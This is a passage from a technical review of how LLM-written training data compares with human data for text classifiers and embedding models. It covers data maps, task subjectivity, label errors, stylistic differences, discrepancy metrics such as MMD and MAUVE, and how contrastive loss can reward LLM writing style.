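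The experiment gave similar results in Spanish and French, where the human reviews were machine-translated. On Yelp reviews, the best synthetic sets did about as well as the human data (49.3 against 49.7 in Spanish, 48.4 against 48.0 in French). On film reviews, the human data outperformed the best synthetic set by about nine points in each language. Some of the human data's advantage therefore seems specific to the film-review dataset, perhaps because of where its annotators drew the line between "positive" and "very positive".

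Larger generators raised scores, but only a little on sentiment. When the prompt contained no examples, the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma gave sentiment scores of 39.3, 42.2 and 42.5, and part-of-speech scores of 69.5, 81.0 and 83.7.

Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, used a newer generator, GPT-5-nano, to write 10,000 course reviews. Their classifiers had to detect which aspects of a course a student was commenting on, such as workload or exam fairness. Classifiers trained only on the synthetic reviews scored 52% as high as a model trained on real feedback in one collection, and 60% as high in another. Part of that loss comes from mismatched data. The synthetic reviews average 117 words, while the first collection consists of single sentences, and only nine of the 20 synthetic aspects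 have a counterpart there. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and the other generators in this section are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores don't show the best that LLM-written data can do.

### How easily a model learns each example

To compare the two kinds of text as training material, Lago and colleagues drew data maps, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020. A data map places each training example according to how the model's prediction for it develops during training. Let $p_t(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the example's own label $y$ at step $t$ of $T$, and $\hat y_t$ the label it ranks first. The three coordinates are confidence, variability and correctness:

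$$\gamma=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_t(y\mid x)-\gamma\big)^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_t=y]$$

Suppose the correct label for a review is "very positive", and the model gives that label probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 over four steps, ranking another label first only at the first step. The review's confidence is 0.65, its variability about 0.23 and its correctness 0.75. A second review gets 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, for a confidence of 0.96 and a variability of 0.04. The second review is easy because it has high confidence and low variability. A hard example has low confidence and low variability, and an ambiguous one has high variability because the model keeps changing its prediction.

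Lago and colleagues compared the maps using Cliff's delta. For correctness, this is the chance that a random synthetic example scores higher than a random human one, minus the chance of the reverse. It was positive for most LLMs on sentiment and emotion, so the synthetic examples were generally easier to learn. The emotion data from the largest Gemma model contained no hard examples. In parsing, delta was strongly negative and the synthetic data had no easy region, which would be expected if many of the annotations were wrong.

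Each map describes the same set that its classifier was trained on. High confidence on a synthetic set therefore means that the labels are easy to predict from LLM text, but the same cues may not work on human text. Writing reviews to fit a given label encourages obvious cues. For example, a "very positive" review by the largest Gemma model ends "Highly recommend experiencing it yourself!" The classifier consistently got wrong a human sentence with the same label, which praises a director who "rejects patent solutions to dramatize life's messiness".

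Lago and colleagues then trained classifiers on only the easiest third of each set, the sentences with the highest confidence. The easy human sentences gave a sentiment score of 56.5, nearly as good as the whole human set. The easy synthetic sentences gave 17.6 for Llama, 19.9 for Gemma 12B, 28.9 for Qwen and 38.6 for Olmo. This is probably because easy human sentences still express sentiment in many different ways, while the easiest synthetic ones repeat a few stock signals, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

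The sentiment result is also less reliable than it looks. The classifier trained on Llama's easy third scored exactly 20.0 on Yelp, which is the score for giving every review the same label when five labels are equally common. Its training had probably failed. The same thing happened with a random third of Olmo's data, so easy examples can't be the only cause. On emotion, training on the easy third instead of a random third lowered the score from 58.9 to 51.5 for human text but raised it for three of the four synthetic datasets. Classifiers trained on easy synthetic examples scored lower than those trained on easy human ones on both tasks, but selecting easy examples lowered the synthetic scores more than the human score only on sentiment.

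Selecting by correctness worked better. Training on the third of Qwen's emotion data that the model most often classified correctly gave a score of 49.0, compared with 40.8 for the full set, and the score for Gemma 12B's sentiment data rose from 38.3 to 42.4. This selection probably helps by discarding examples whose labels don't fit their texts. But the score for Qwen's sentiment data fell from 40.4 to 35.5.

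### Clear-cut labels and matters of judgement

The idea that the loss depends on the task comes from *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts per label for each of ten tasks, and cut the larger of the real and synthetic sets to the size of the smaller. In one condition the LLM saw no real data, and in the other each prompt included a few real examples for it to imitate without rewriting them. To rank the tasks by objectivity, they had 54 crowd workers compare pairs of tasks and choose the more objective one.

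The table gives macro F1 for RoBERTa, with the tasks ordered roughly from the most objective to the most subjective.

| Task | Real data | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Relations between entities | 97.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| Film reviews | 89.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Spam text messages | 97.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 91.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
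| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 | 83.3 |
| Emotion in tweets | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 | 61.5 |
| Financial sentiment | 85.0 | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 | 84.0 |

Li and colleagues report an average loss of 16.9 points without examples and 6.7 with them. (The second figure seems to rest on a slip in the film-review row, where they enter a loss of 6.6 points as 1.6. The corrected average is about 7.2.)

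The two largest drops in score may be due not only to subjectivity but also to missing shortcuts that work only within the dataset. When crowd workers labelled samples from the humour and sarcasm tests, their agreement was barely above chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.06 for humour and 0.01 for sarcasm. Yet RoBERTa trained on real data scored 96.7 and 91.8 on these tasks. If people can't agree on what is funny, a classifier can hardly score that high by judging humour, so it must be using something else in the real texts. The sarcasm set, for example, consists of headlines from selected news sources, and a classifier could learn each source's style. An LLM asked only for sarcastic headlines is unlikely to reproduce those styles.

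Li and colleagues also found that, within most tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic data generated without examples were more accurate on texts whose labels people agreed on. Classifiers trained on real data showed the same pattern, but usually more weakly.

Detecting irony in tweets is the exception to the general loss. When the prompt included real examples, classifiers trained on synthetic tweets beat those trained on real ones by 9.3 points, both with RoBERTa and with BERT, an older encoder. Li and colleagues suggest that this task suits an LLM because ironic tweets are a form of creative writing with few rules. But when the same LLM wrote tweets without examples, RoBERTa scored 16.2 points lower than it did with real data. The real tweets in the prompt must therefore have supplied something important, perhaps the kind of irony that the annotators had in mind.

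Examples in the prompt helped RoBERTa on all ten of these tasks, but Lago and colleagues found less consistent gains. Two examples raised the largest Gemma's parsing score from 14.6 to 36.2 and Llama's score on Spanish emotion from 4.9 to 32.3. On English sentiment, they often made no difference or lowered the score. Examples seem to help most when the LLM would otherwise get the format or the task wrong.

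Training data is also hard to synthesise for tasks that need a label for every word, even when the labels are fairly objective. Tang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Does Synthetic Data Generation of LLMs Help Clinical Text Mining?*, used ChatGPT to write training sentences in the style of medical papers. Models trained on these sentences to decide whether a sentence links a gene to a disease averaged an F1 of 83.6, about as good as the best models trained on real data. Models trained to mark every disease or chemical name averaged 64.0, compared with about 89 for the best models trained on real data.

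### Wrong labels on real text

In all of these experiments the LLM determined both the text and how well it fit its label, so the damage may have come from poorly matched labels rather than the writing. Lu and Smith separated the two by training classifiers on real texts labelled by an LLM. Besides the losses in accuracy described earlier, they found that training became less stable. They trained each classifier five times and measured the share of test texts that got the same prediction every time. On political manifestos this was 82% with human labels and 30% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter LLM. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.5%. Macro F1 fell further, from 79.4 to 60.6, because the LLM was worst at labelling the rarer classes.

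A larger LLM didn't always label better. On offensive tweets, accuracy was 91.1% with human labels, 86.9% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter LLM and 83.9% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter one. Scores also levelled off sooner as Lu and Smith added training texts, which their error formula predicts.

They tried two ways of replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones. Replacing the labels that the LLM was least certain about barely helped on the manifestos (71.1% accuracy). Asking the LLM several times with different examples, and replacing the labels that changed, raised accuracy to 81.6% and made the predictions about as stable as with human labels. The second method needs several LLM runs per text, which reduces the saving.

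Better labelling can therefore remove much of the loss. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers trained on labels that several LLMs agreed on, which matched classifiers trained on human labels. When Aperstein and Apartsin trained only on the synthetic course reviews whose labels had the least support in the text, as judged by an LLM, performance on real feedback collapsed. So a low score for a fully synthetic dataset is weak evidence that LLM prose is the problem unless someone has also checked the labels.

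### When there is little real text

Synthetic data looks best when the alternative is a very small real dataset. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Synthline*, trained BERT to sort software requirements by six kinds of defect, such as ambiguity. Training on 70% of their 131 real requirements gave a macro-averaged precision of 0.310 and recall of 0.256. Training instead on 5,313 requirements from DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.425 and 0.334, and training on 6,703 from GPT-4o gave 0.372 and 0.329.

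This result favors synthetic data, but only weakly. The test set had about 39 requirements, and none of the models was good, given that guessing at random among six labels gives a recall of about 0.17. The real-data model also had very little training. Six passes over about 92 requirements in batches of 32 come to 18 updates, while the DeepSeek model had about 1,000. Repeating the real requirements until the two sets were the same size would have shown how much of the gain came from extra training alone. In the patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, repetition accounted for most of a similar gain. The amount of data wasn't the only factor in *Synthline*, though, because combining the two synthetic sets lowered precision to 0.308.

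Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*. They had Llama-3 70B write examples in 11 languages for sentiment, topic and intent (what a user wants a virtual assistant to do), with ten human examples in each prompt. They then fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on equal numbers of human or synthetic texts and repeated every run 20 times. With up to about 100 training texts, classifiers trained on either kind did about equally well. Beyond that, adding human texts kept improving the classifier, while the gains from synthetic texts levelled off. At 400 texts, classifiers trained on human data scored up to 5 points higher in English and German, and up to 10 points higher in the nine languages with less text available.

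Pecher and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of variety in the synthetic text. Their prompts didn't ask for variety, so prompts that do might postpone the plateau. Training on synthetic data also produced more failed runs, in which the classifier did worse than chance. Lu and Smith similarly found that LLM labels made training less stable. On English sarcasm, classifiers trained on human data scored no more than 4 points of macro F1 higher, far less than the 30-point gap that Li and colleagues found. But in Pecher and colleagues' sarcasm experiment, extra examples barely helped with either kind of data, so a larger gap was unlikely.

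A developer with a hundred real examples can therefore lose little accuracy by training on a hundred synthetic ones instead, and the LLM can supply more at low cost. The small classifiers were also often more accurate than the LLM that wrote their training data. When Pecher and colleagues trained or prompted smaller models with all the synthetic texts, those models were on average 10 points more accurate than Llama-3 70B classifying the test texts directly.

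### Does synthetic data strengthen shortcuts?

A classifier can score well on an ordinary test while relying on a rule that fails on unusual cases. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) suspected that LLM-written data would strengthen such rules. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test is designed to expose this shortcut and two similar ones.

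Zhang and Pavlick first trained Llama-2-7B classifiers on between zero and about 392,000 real examples. They then trained each one further on up to 73,080 examples, either real or written by another copy of Llama-2-7B. On an ordinary test, real and synthetic examples were almost equally useful. On HANS, real examples helped more or did less harm in most settings, but synthetic examples didn't consistently make the classifiers worse. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that ordinary scores would rise while HANS scores fell, but this happened clearly from only one of the six starting points.

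The shortcut was more common in the synthetic data. Among pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the second used only words from the first in 3.9% of synthetic pairs and 1.6% of real ones. Such overlap was also more common in synthetic pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, so it predicted the label only slightly better than in the real data. When Zhang and Pavlick chose only synthetic examples that obeyed the shortcut, accuracy fell towards zero on cases where the shortcut fails. A classifier can therefore learn the shortcut from synthetic data, but it didn't learn it strongly from this generator's ordinary output. This is a favourable case for synthetic data because the generator had itself trained on the full set of real examples, whereas an LLM working from a short prompt has much less to keep its examples close to the real ones.

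## How does LLM-written text differ from human text, and how is the difference measured?

LLM-written text is usually more uniform than human text. Its wording tends to be more predictable, its sentences vary less in structure, and the same phrases recur across thousands of documents. Researchers can measure the overall difference as a single score by embedding both kinds of text and comparing the two sets of vectors. These scores depend heavily on the method used to compute them, and so far they poorly predict which synthetic data will train the better model.

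### Five parts of the gap

The synthetic-real gap is the difference between the distributions of synthetic and real training examples. The most visible part of it is style. A disappointed customer might type "gave up after 10 mins, dont bother", while an LLM asked for a negative review usually writes complete, correctly spelled sentences. Synthetic text can also differ in genre, or the kind of document. In the patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, the synthetic question-and-answer lists are a different genre from real patents. A third difference is content coverage, which means which subjects appear and how often. In the same study's full set of real training patents, the rarest label occurs twice and the most common 2,551 times, but the prompts aimed for 500 synthetic texts per label.

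Synthetic texts may also lack variety. Lago and colleagues, for example, had to remove near-copied sentences from synthetic film reviews. Finally, labels can be wrong. An LLM asked for a "positive" review may write one that human annotators would grade "very positive".

A dataset can have any of these faults without the others. The scores described below compare only the texts, so a synthetic dataset could get a perfect score even if every label were wrong.

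### Wording and grammar

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each word $w_i$ the probability $p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$, the perplexity of $N$ words is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text would have a perplexity of 50. LLM text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because an LLM mostly picks words that another LLM would also rate as likely. But this isn't true of every model. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compared the work of well-known writers, including Walt Whitman, with LLM imitations. In two of the comparisons, imitations by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had significantly lower perplexity than the originals, while those by Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not differ significantly.

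Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared the grammar of news writing by journalists and LLMs. They gave LLMs the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles, had them write the opening paragraph, and analysed every sentence with a detailed, hand-built grammar of English. They measured variety with the Shannon index, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of grammatical construction $i$. The index is high when a text uses many constructions about equally often. The journalists' paragraphs scored higher than every LLM's. About 32% of the journalists' sentences in 2025 had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1–4% for the newer LLMs, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer LLMs also used fewer names, dates and measurements, so part of the difference in grammar comes from a difference in content.

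LLMs from 2023 were closer to the journalists' share of short sentences, at 35–39%. These older models simply continued the text, while the newer ones had been trained to follow instructions and were asked for one paragraph of several sentences. Either change could have removed the short sentences, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that LLMs drift away from human writing as they improve. Human and LLM sentences also differ outside news. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that people's summaries had more complex sentence structures than LLM summaries, across families of models.

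Models from early 2026 still have a recognisable style, at least when they rewrite. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. Each feature moved in the same direction under all three models. The revised stories had fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of"), and they had longer words and a more varied vocabulary.

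*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found that nearly all studies, with two exceptions, reported a less varied vocabulary in LLM text than in human text. A later result seems to contradict this. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared documents by eight LLMs with human ones in five domains, and found that the LLM documents averaged two standard deviations higher on lexical diversity.

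Much of the conflict may come from counting repetition within single documents in some studies and across collections in others. A single LLM document can avoid repeating its own words while thousands of such documents all use the same ones. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) counted across whole collections, using 8 million tokens of human text and 8 million from a mixture of LLMs. The human sample had about 123,000 distinct words and the LLM sample 46,000. Distinct four-word sequences made up 89% of all such sequences in the human text and 69% in the LLM text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human sample and 2,787 times in the LLM sample. Some of this repetition may come from the prompts, because texts that answer the same prompt will share phrases whether humans or LLMs write them.

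*A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in one dataset. Twelve LLMs wrote 50 texts for each of about 5,000 prompts, and people had written essays for 15 of the prompts. Within a text, 61–86% of the LLMs' words were unique, compared with 43% in the human essays. But texts that one LLM wrote for the same prompt were more similar to each other than essays by different people were. The first comparison is weaker because longer texts repeat more words, and several of the LLMs were limited to 250 or 512 tokens.

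This explanation doesn't account for every result, since *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found more varied vocabulary in human texts even within single summaries. Variety across the collection probably matters more for training an encoder, because the encoder learns from all the texts together.

### Comparing two sets of embeddings

Counting words and constructions shows where two collections of text differ. To measure how much they differ overall, researchers embed both collections and compare the embeddings. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this with cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.30 between two LLM texts, 0.47 between two human texts, and 1.60 between a human text and an LLM text. The LLM texts therefore formed a tighter cluster than the human texts.

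The distance of 1.60 looks too large to come from the texts alone. It corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.60, so the vectors point in largely opposite directions, which ordinary encoders rarely produce for two English texts. The encoder was a RoBERTa model with contrastive training, which probably pushed the two sources apart. On a second dataset, which contains texts altered to fool detectors, the distances were 0.19 within LLM text, 0.87 within human text and 0.79 between them. LLM texts were still much closer to each other than human texts were, but human texts were now, on average, slightly closer to LLM texts than to other human texts.

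**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) combines these three kinds of comparison into one score. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two vectors are. If $x$ and $x'$ are random real embeddings and $y$ and $y'$ random synthetic ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The result is large when texts are more similar to others from their own source than to texts from the other source. The simplest kernel is the linear one, $k(x,y)=x\cdot y$, which reduces the formula to the squared distance between the average real vector and the average synthetic vector.

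Suppose that two real texts have the embeddings (0, 2) and (4, 2), and two synthetic texts have (3, 2) and (3, 4). Over all pairs, including each text paired with itself, the average dot product is 8 among the real texts, 18 among the synthetic ones and 12 between the two groups. The squared discrepancy is therefore 8 + 18 − 2 × 12 = 2. Comparing the average embeddings is quicker and gives the same answer. They are (2, 2) for the real texts and (3, 3) for the synthetic ones, so the squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2.

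If the synthetic texts are instead at (1, 2) and (3, 2), their average is (2, 2), the same as the real average, so the linear-kernel discrepancy is zero even though the real texts are 4 apart and the synthetic ones only 2. An LLM that wrote only typical examples of a subject could therefore get a perfect score. A Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$, detects the difference in spread and gives a squared discrepancy of 0.45.

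For vectors of length 1, the squared linear-kernel discrepancy equals twice the average cosine distance between the two groups, minus the sum of the average distances within each group. The distances Zeng and colleagues report therefore imply a squared discrepancy of about 2.4 on their first dataset and 0.5 on the altered texts, out of a maximum of 4.

The **Fréchet distance** takes spread into account by design. It summarises each cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Writing $P$ for real and $Q$ for synthetic text, the quantity that people usually report is

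$$\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the second toy example the means are equal, and the variances along the first coordinate are 4 and 1, so the distance is 4 + 1 − 2√4 = 1. Two clouds with the same mean and covariance get a distance of zero even if one consists of separate clumps and the other is an even spread.

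**MAUVE** sorts the embeddings of both collections into clusters and records the share of each collection in each cluster, giving a histogram $p$ for the human text and $q$ for the synthetic text. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each histogram from mixtures $r=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$, for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)$ is large when the LLM writes things that people don't, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ is large when people write things that the LLM doesn't. The two divergences are rescaled and plotted against each other, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 1 means that the histograms match, and a score near 0 means that they barely overlap. In the patent study, every synthetic set scored below 0.03, too close to 0 for MAUVE to be useful for ranking them.

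A more direct method is to **train a classifier to tell the two sources apart** and test it on texts it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means it found no usable difference. On 1,000 test texts, guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so even 55% accuracy would be strong evidence of a difference. Shan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only 14 measurements of style, such as lexical diversity, sentence length and punctuation. It was more than 90% accurate in most settings, but only 79% on texts from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes word choice more random, lowered accuracy only from 82.2% to 79.5%.

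An advantage of the classifier is that its weights show which features separate the sources. But high accuracy doesn't mean the difference is important, because a harmless formatting habit can identify a source as reliably as a serious gap in content.

### Why scores from different studies don't compare

All these scores depend on how the texts are converted into numbers. Smith and colleagues found that GPT-4's texts were unlike GPT-3.5's when compared by the words they contained, but similar when compared by BERT embeddings. Both results are valid because they concern different properties of the text. If a synthetic set has the right topics but the wrong style, an encoder that places texts mainly by topic will give it a low discrepancy, while one trained to detect LLM text will give it a high one.

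Sample size matters too. The average of a few vectors is a noisy estimate, and the noise makes two collections look further apart than they are. With $n$ real and $m$ synthetic texts, the simple calculation used in the toy example gives, on average,

$$\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{m}$$

The last two terms remain even if both samples come from the same source. For texts as spread out as the human ones in Zeng and colleagues' first dataset, noise alone would produce a squared discrepancy of about 0.006 between two samples of 165, and about 0.0001 between two samples of 9,566. Corrected formulas remove this bias, but the estimate still varies more when samples are small. The Fréchet distance needs even more data. The patent study used encoders with 768 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries, and 165 patents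 are far too few to determine them.

This makes one trend in the patent study hard to interpret. For texts from Qwen2.5-7B, the discrepancy from real patents fell from 0.070 with 165 real patents to 0.025 with 781 and 0.005 with 9,566. Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest that the synthetic texts covered the real distribution better when the LLM had more real examples to draw on. They may be right, but less noise in the larger samples would also have lowered the discrepancy.

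Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, measured how much sampling affects their test for differences between human and synthetic texts. They define a text's depth as 2 minus its average cosine distance from the human texts, so more typical texts are deeper. The test estimates the probability that a random human text is no deeper than a random synthetic one, which is 0.5 if the two collections match. For a human dataset of sentence pairs and its synthetic counterpart, the probability was 0.41, so the synthetic texts were somewhat more unusual. Estimates from a handful of texts varied widely around 0.41, but with 500 texts from each collection their standard deviation was 0.009.

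All five synthetic datasets tested differed measurably from the human originals. But the test detects only synthetic texts that lie too far from the middle of the human texts. Synthetic texts that cluster around that middle would push the probability above 0.5 and pass, so the test can miss a lack of variety, which is one of the most common faults of LLM text.

### Does a smaller gap predict a better model?

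Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested whether LLM-written patents that are closer to real ones make better training data. For each size of real training set, they used seven generation setups (six LLMs, one of them with two ways of choosing examples for the prompt) to produce 14 sets of patents, one by full synthesis and one by paraphrase from each setup. They measured each set's discrepancy from real patents and how much adding the set improved a classifier's micro F1. If closer text were better training data, the two measures would be negatively correlated. The correlation was +0.95 with 165 real patents, −0.50 with 781, −0.73 with 1,409 and −0.05 with 9,566.

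The +0.95 correlation between discrepancy and classifier score mostly reflects the size of the sets rather than a benefit from less realistic text. Full synthesis produced about 25,000 texts per set, 50 to 70 times as many as paraphrase, which had 165 patents to rewrite and yielded about 410. The fully synthetic texts were also further from real patents, with an average discrepancy of 0.071 against 0.028. The BERT-for-Patents classifier reached a micro F1 of 0.63 to 0.70 with the fully synthetic sets and exactly zero with every paraphrased one. The 14 points therefore form two groups, and any property on which the groups differ will correlate strongly with the classifier's score.

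The paraphrased sets probably failed because they gave the classifier too little training. It trained in batches of 16 for at most ten passes through the data, so it got at most about 360 updates from the real patents and their paraphrases. A single pass through a fully synthetic set gave it nearly 1,600 updates. This fits the earlier finding that repeating the 165 real patents produced most of the same jump.

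Size may not fully explain the correlation. Among the seven fully synthetic sets alone, the published scores still give a correlation of about +0.8. The set with the highest discrepancy came from prompts with examples chosen to be dissimilar, and it also trained the best classifier, so extra variety may have raised both the discrepancy and the F1 score. But seven sets are very few, and their F1 scores differ by at most 0.07.

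The negative correlations have a similar weakness. With 781 real patents, the correlation was −0.50 across all 14 sets but about +0.4 among the fully synthetic sets from the six LLMs with ordinary prompts. The overall correlation is negative because the paraphrases were closer to real patents and, by that point, also slightly better training data. The −0.73 with 1,409 patents may have the same cause. If so, it reflects a difference between two methods of generation and doesn't help much in choosing between two sets made by the same method.

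A lower discrepancy doesn't necessarily make synthetic text more useful. An exact copy of the real training set has a discrepancy of zero, but it contains nothing that the classifier hasn't already seen. Useful synthetic text has to be realistic and also add something new, and the discrepancy measures only how realistic it is.

In experiments by Lago and colleagues, LLM-written data whose data map was more similar to that of human data also did not always train a better classifier. A data map shows how easily a model learns each training example. They compared the maps using the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. On film reviews, the map for Llama's data was among the closest to the human one, but Olmo's data trained a slightly better classifier even though its map was less similar.

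LLM ratings of the text did not predict classifier performance well either. In the patent study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 16,000 synthetic patents from 1 to 5 for technical plausibility, novelty and the fit between text and labels. Each generator's average rating correlated only weakly (0.24) with the F1 of the classifier trained on its texts. The correlation was 0.13 for plausibility alone and 0.58 for label fit alone. Gemma-3-12b received the highest overall rating, but in the setting with 165 real patents, the classifier trained on its fully synthetic texts ranked only fourth among those for the six LLMs.

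The generators' average ratings for label fit were nearly identical, so the ratings did little to distinguish them. The judges also read one patent at a time, so they could not detect that thousands of individually plausible patents were much alike. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that the most reliable check is to train the classifier and test it on held-out real patents.

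## How does writing style end up in an embedding?

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for using any feature, including writing style, that helps it tell matching texts from non-matching ones. If an LLM wrote the matches and people wrote the non-matches, the encoder can learn to treat polished prose as a sign of relevance. If an LLM wrote both, style doesn't separate them, so any harm must have another cause.

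Researchers call a surface property an artefact if it predicts the training label without being part of what the label means. Fluency is an artefact when the passages marked as relevant happen to be better written than the rest.

### Why the loss rewards style

Take a query $q$ and candidate texts $d_0,\dots,d_N$. One candidate is a match, drawn from the distribution $p_+(d\mid q)$, and the others are non-matches, drawn from $p_-(d\mid q)$. Before anyone reads the texts, each position is equally likely to hold the match. The probability that candidate $i$ is the match is therefore proportional to the chance of drawing $d_i$ as a match and all the others as non-matches. Dividing by the chance of drawing every candidate as a non-match gives

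$$P(i)=\frac{p_+(d_i\mid q)/p_-(d_i\mid q)}{\sum_{j}p_+(d_j\mid q)/p_-(d_j\mid q)}$$

The encoder makes its own prediction, $e^{s(q,d_i)/\tau}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates. The InfoNCE loss is lowest on average when this prediction equals $P(i)$, which requires

$$\frac{s^*(q,d)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p_+(d\mid q)}{p_-(d\mid q)}+C(q)$$

The term $C(q)$ can be anything, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the prediction unchanged. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that InfoNCE therefore learns the ratio only up to a constant factor. This factor doesn't affect how documents rank for a given query. The number of non-matches doesn't change the best score either, as van den Oord and colleagues showed. A real encoder can only approximate the best score, because it has to express every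 score as the similarity of two vectors.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, split this ratio into a part for the text's meaning $m$ and a part for its artefacts $a$:

$$\ln\frac{p_+(d\mid q)}{p_-(d\mid q)}=\ln\frac{p_+(m\mid q)}{p_-(m\mid q)}+\ln\frac{p_+(a\mid q,m)}{p_-(a\mid q,m)}$$

The artefact term is zero only if, among texts with the same meaning, the artefact is equally common in matches and non-matches. Otherwise, an encoder that ignores style can't reach the lowest possible loss.

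Suppose that 90% of matches and 30% of non-matches open with a sentence restating the topic, and that this habit is independent of meaning. A text with such an opening gains ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3 = 1.10, while a text without it gets ln(0.1/0.7) = ln(1/7) = −1.95. The difference is 3.04, or about 0.30 in cosine similarity at a temperature of 0.1. In the passport example, the passage on processing times scored only 0.1 higher than the passage on fees. If only the fee passage had the favoured opening, style alone could rank it above the correct passage.

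### When people and LLMs write different sides

If the matching passages in the training data are LLM-written and the non-matching ones are human-written, the encoder learns to score any common feature of the LLM's style positively. This matters even in a collection without LLM text, because the encoder will give higher scores to human passages that happen to share those features.

In their work on hard negatives, Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, with human-written matches and LLM-written non-matches. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The table shows nDCG@10 scores out of 100.

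| Non-matches in training | MS MARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| LLM-written only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 mined and 3 LLM-written | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |

The ratio predicts these near-zero scores when style separates the two groups almost perfectly. The encoder can then minimise the loss by scoring human text above LLM text, whatever the query. That rule is useless for ranking a collection written entirely by people. This case is extreme because the loss Zhang and colleagues describe includes only the non-matches supplied for each query. In-batch negatives would have added human-written non-matches and weakened the shortcut.

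When Zhang and colleagues mixed mined and LLM-written non-matches, the encoder soon learned to recognise the LLM-written ones. The average LLM-written non-match had 1.3 times as much weight in the loss as a mined one at the start of training, but only about 0.5% as much by the end. They also report that the gradients from the LLM-written non-matches stayed as large as those from the mined ones, and they blame those gradients for misdirecting the encoder's training. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in weight, because a non-match's gradient is proportional to its weight in the loss.

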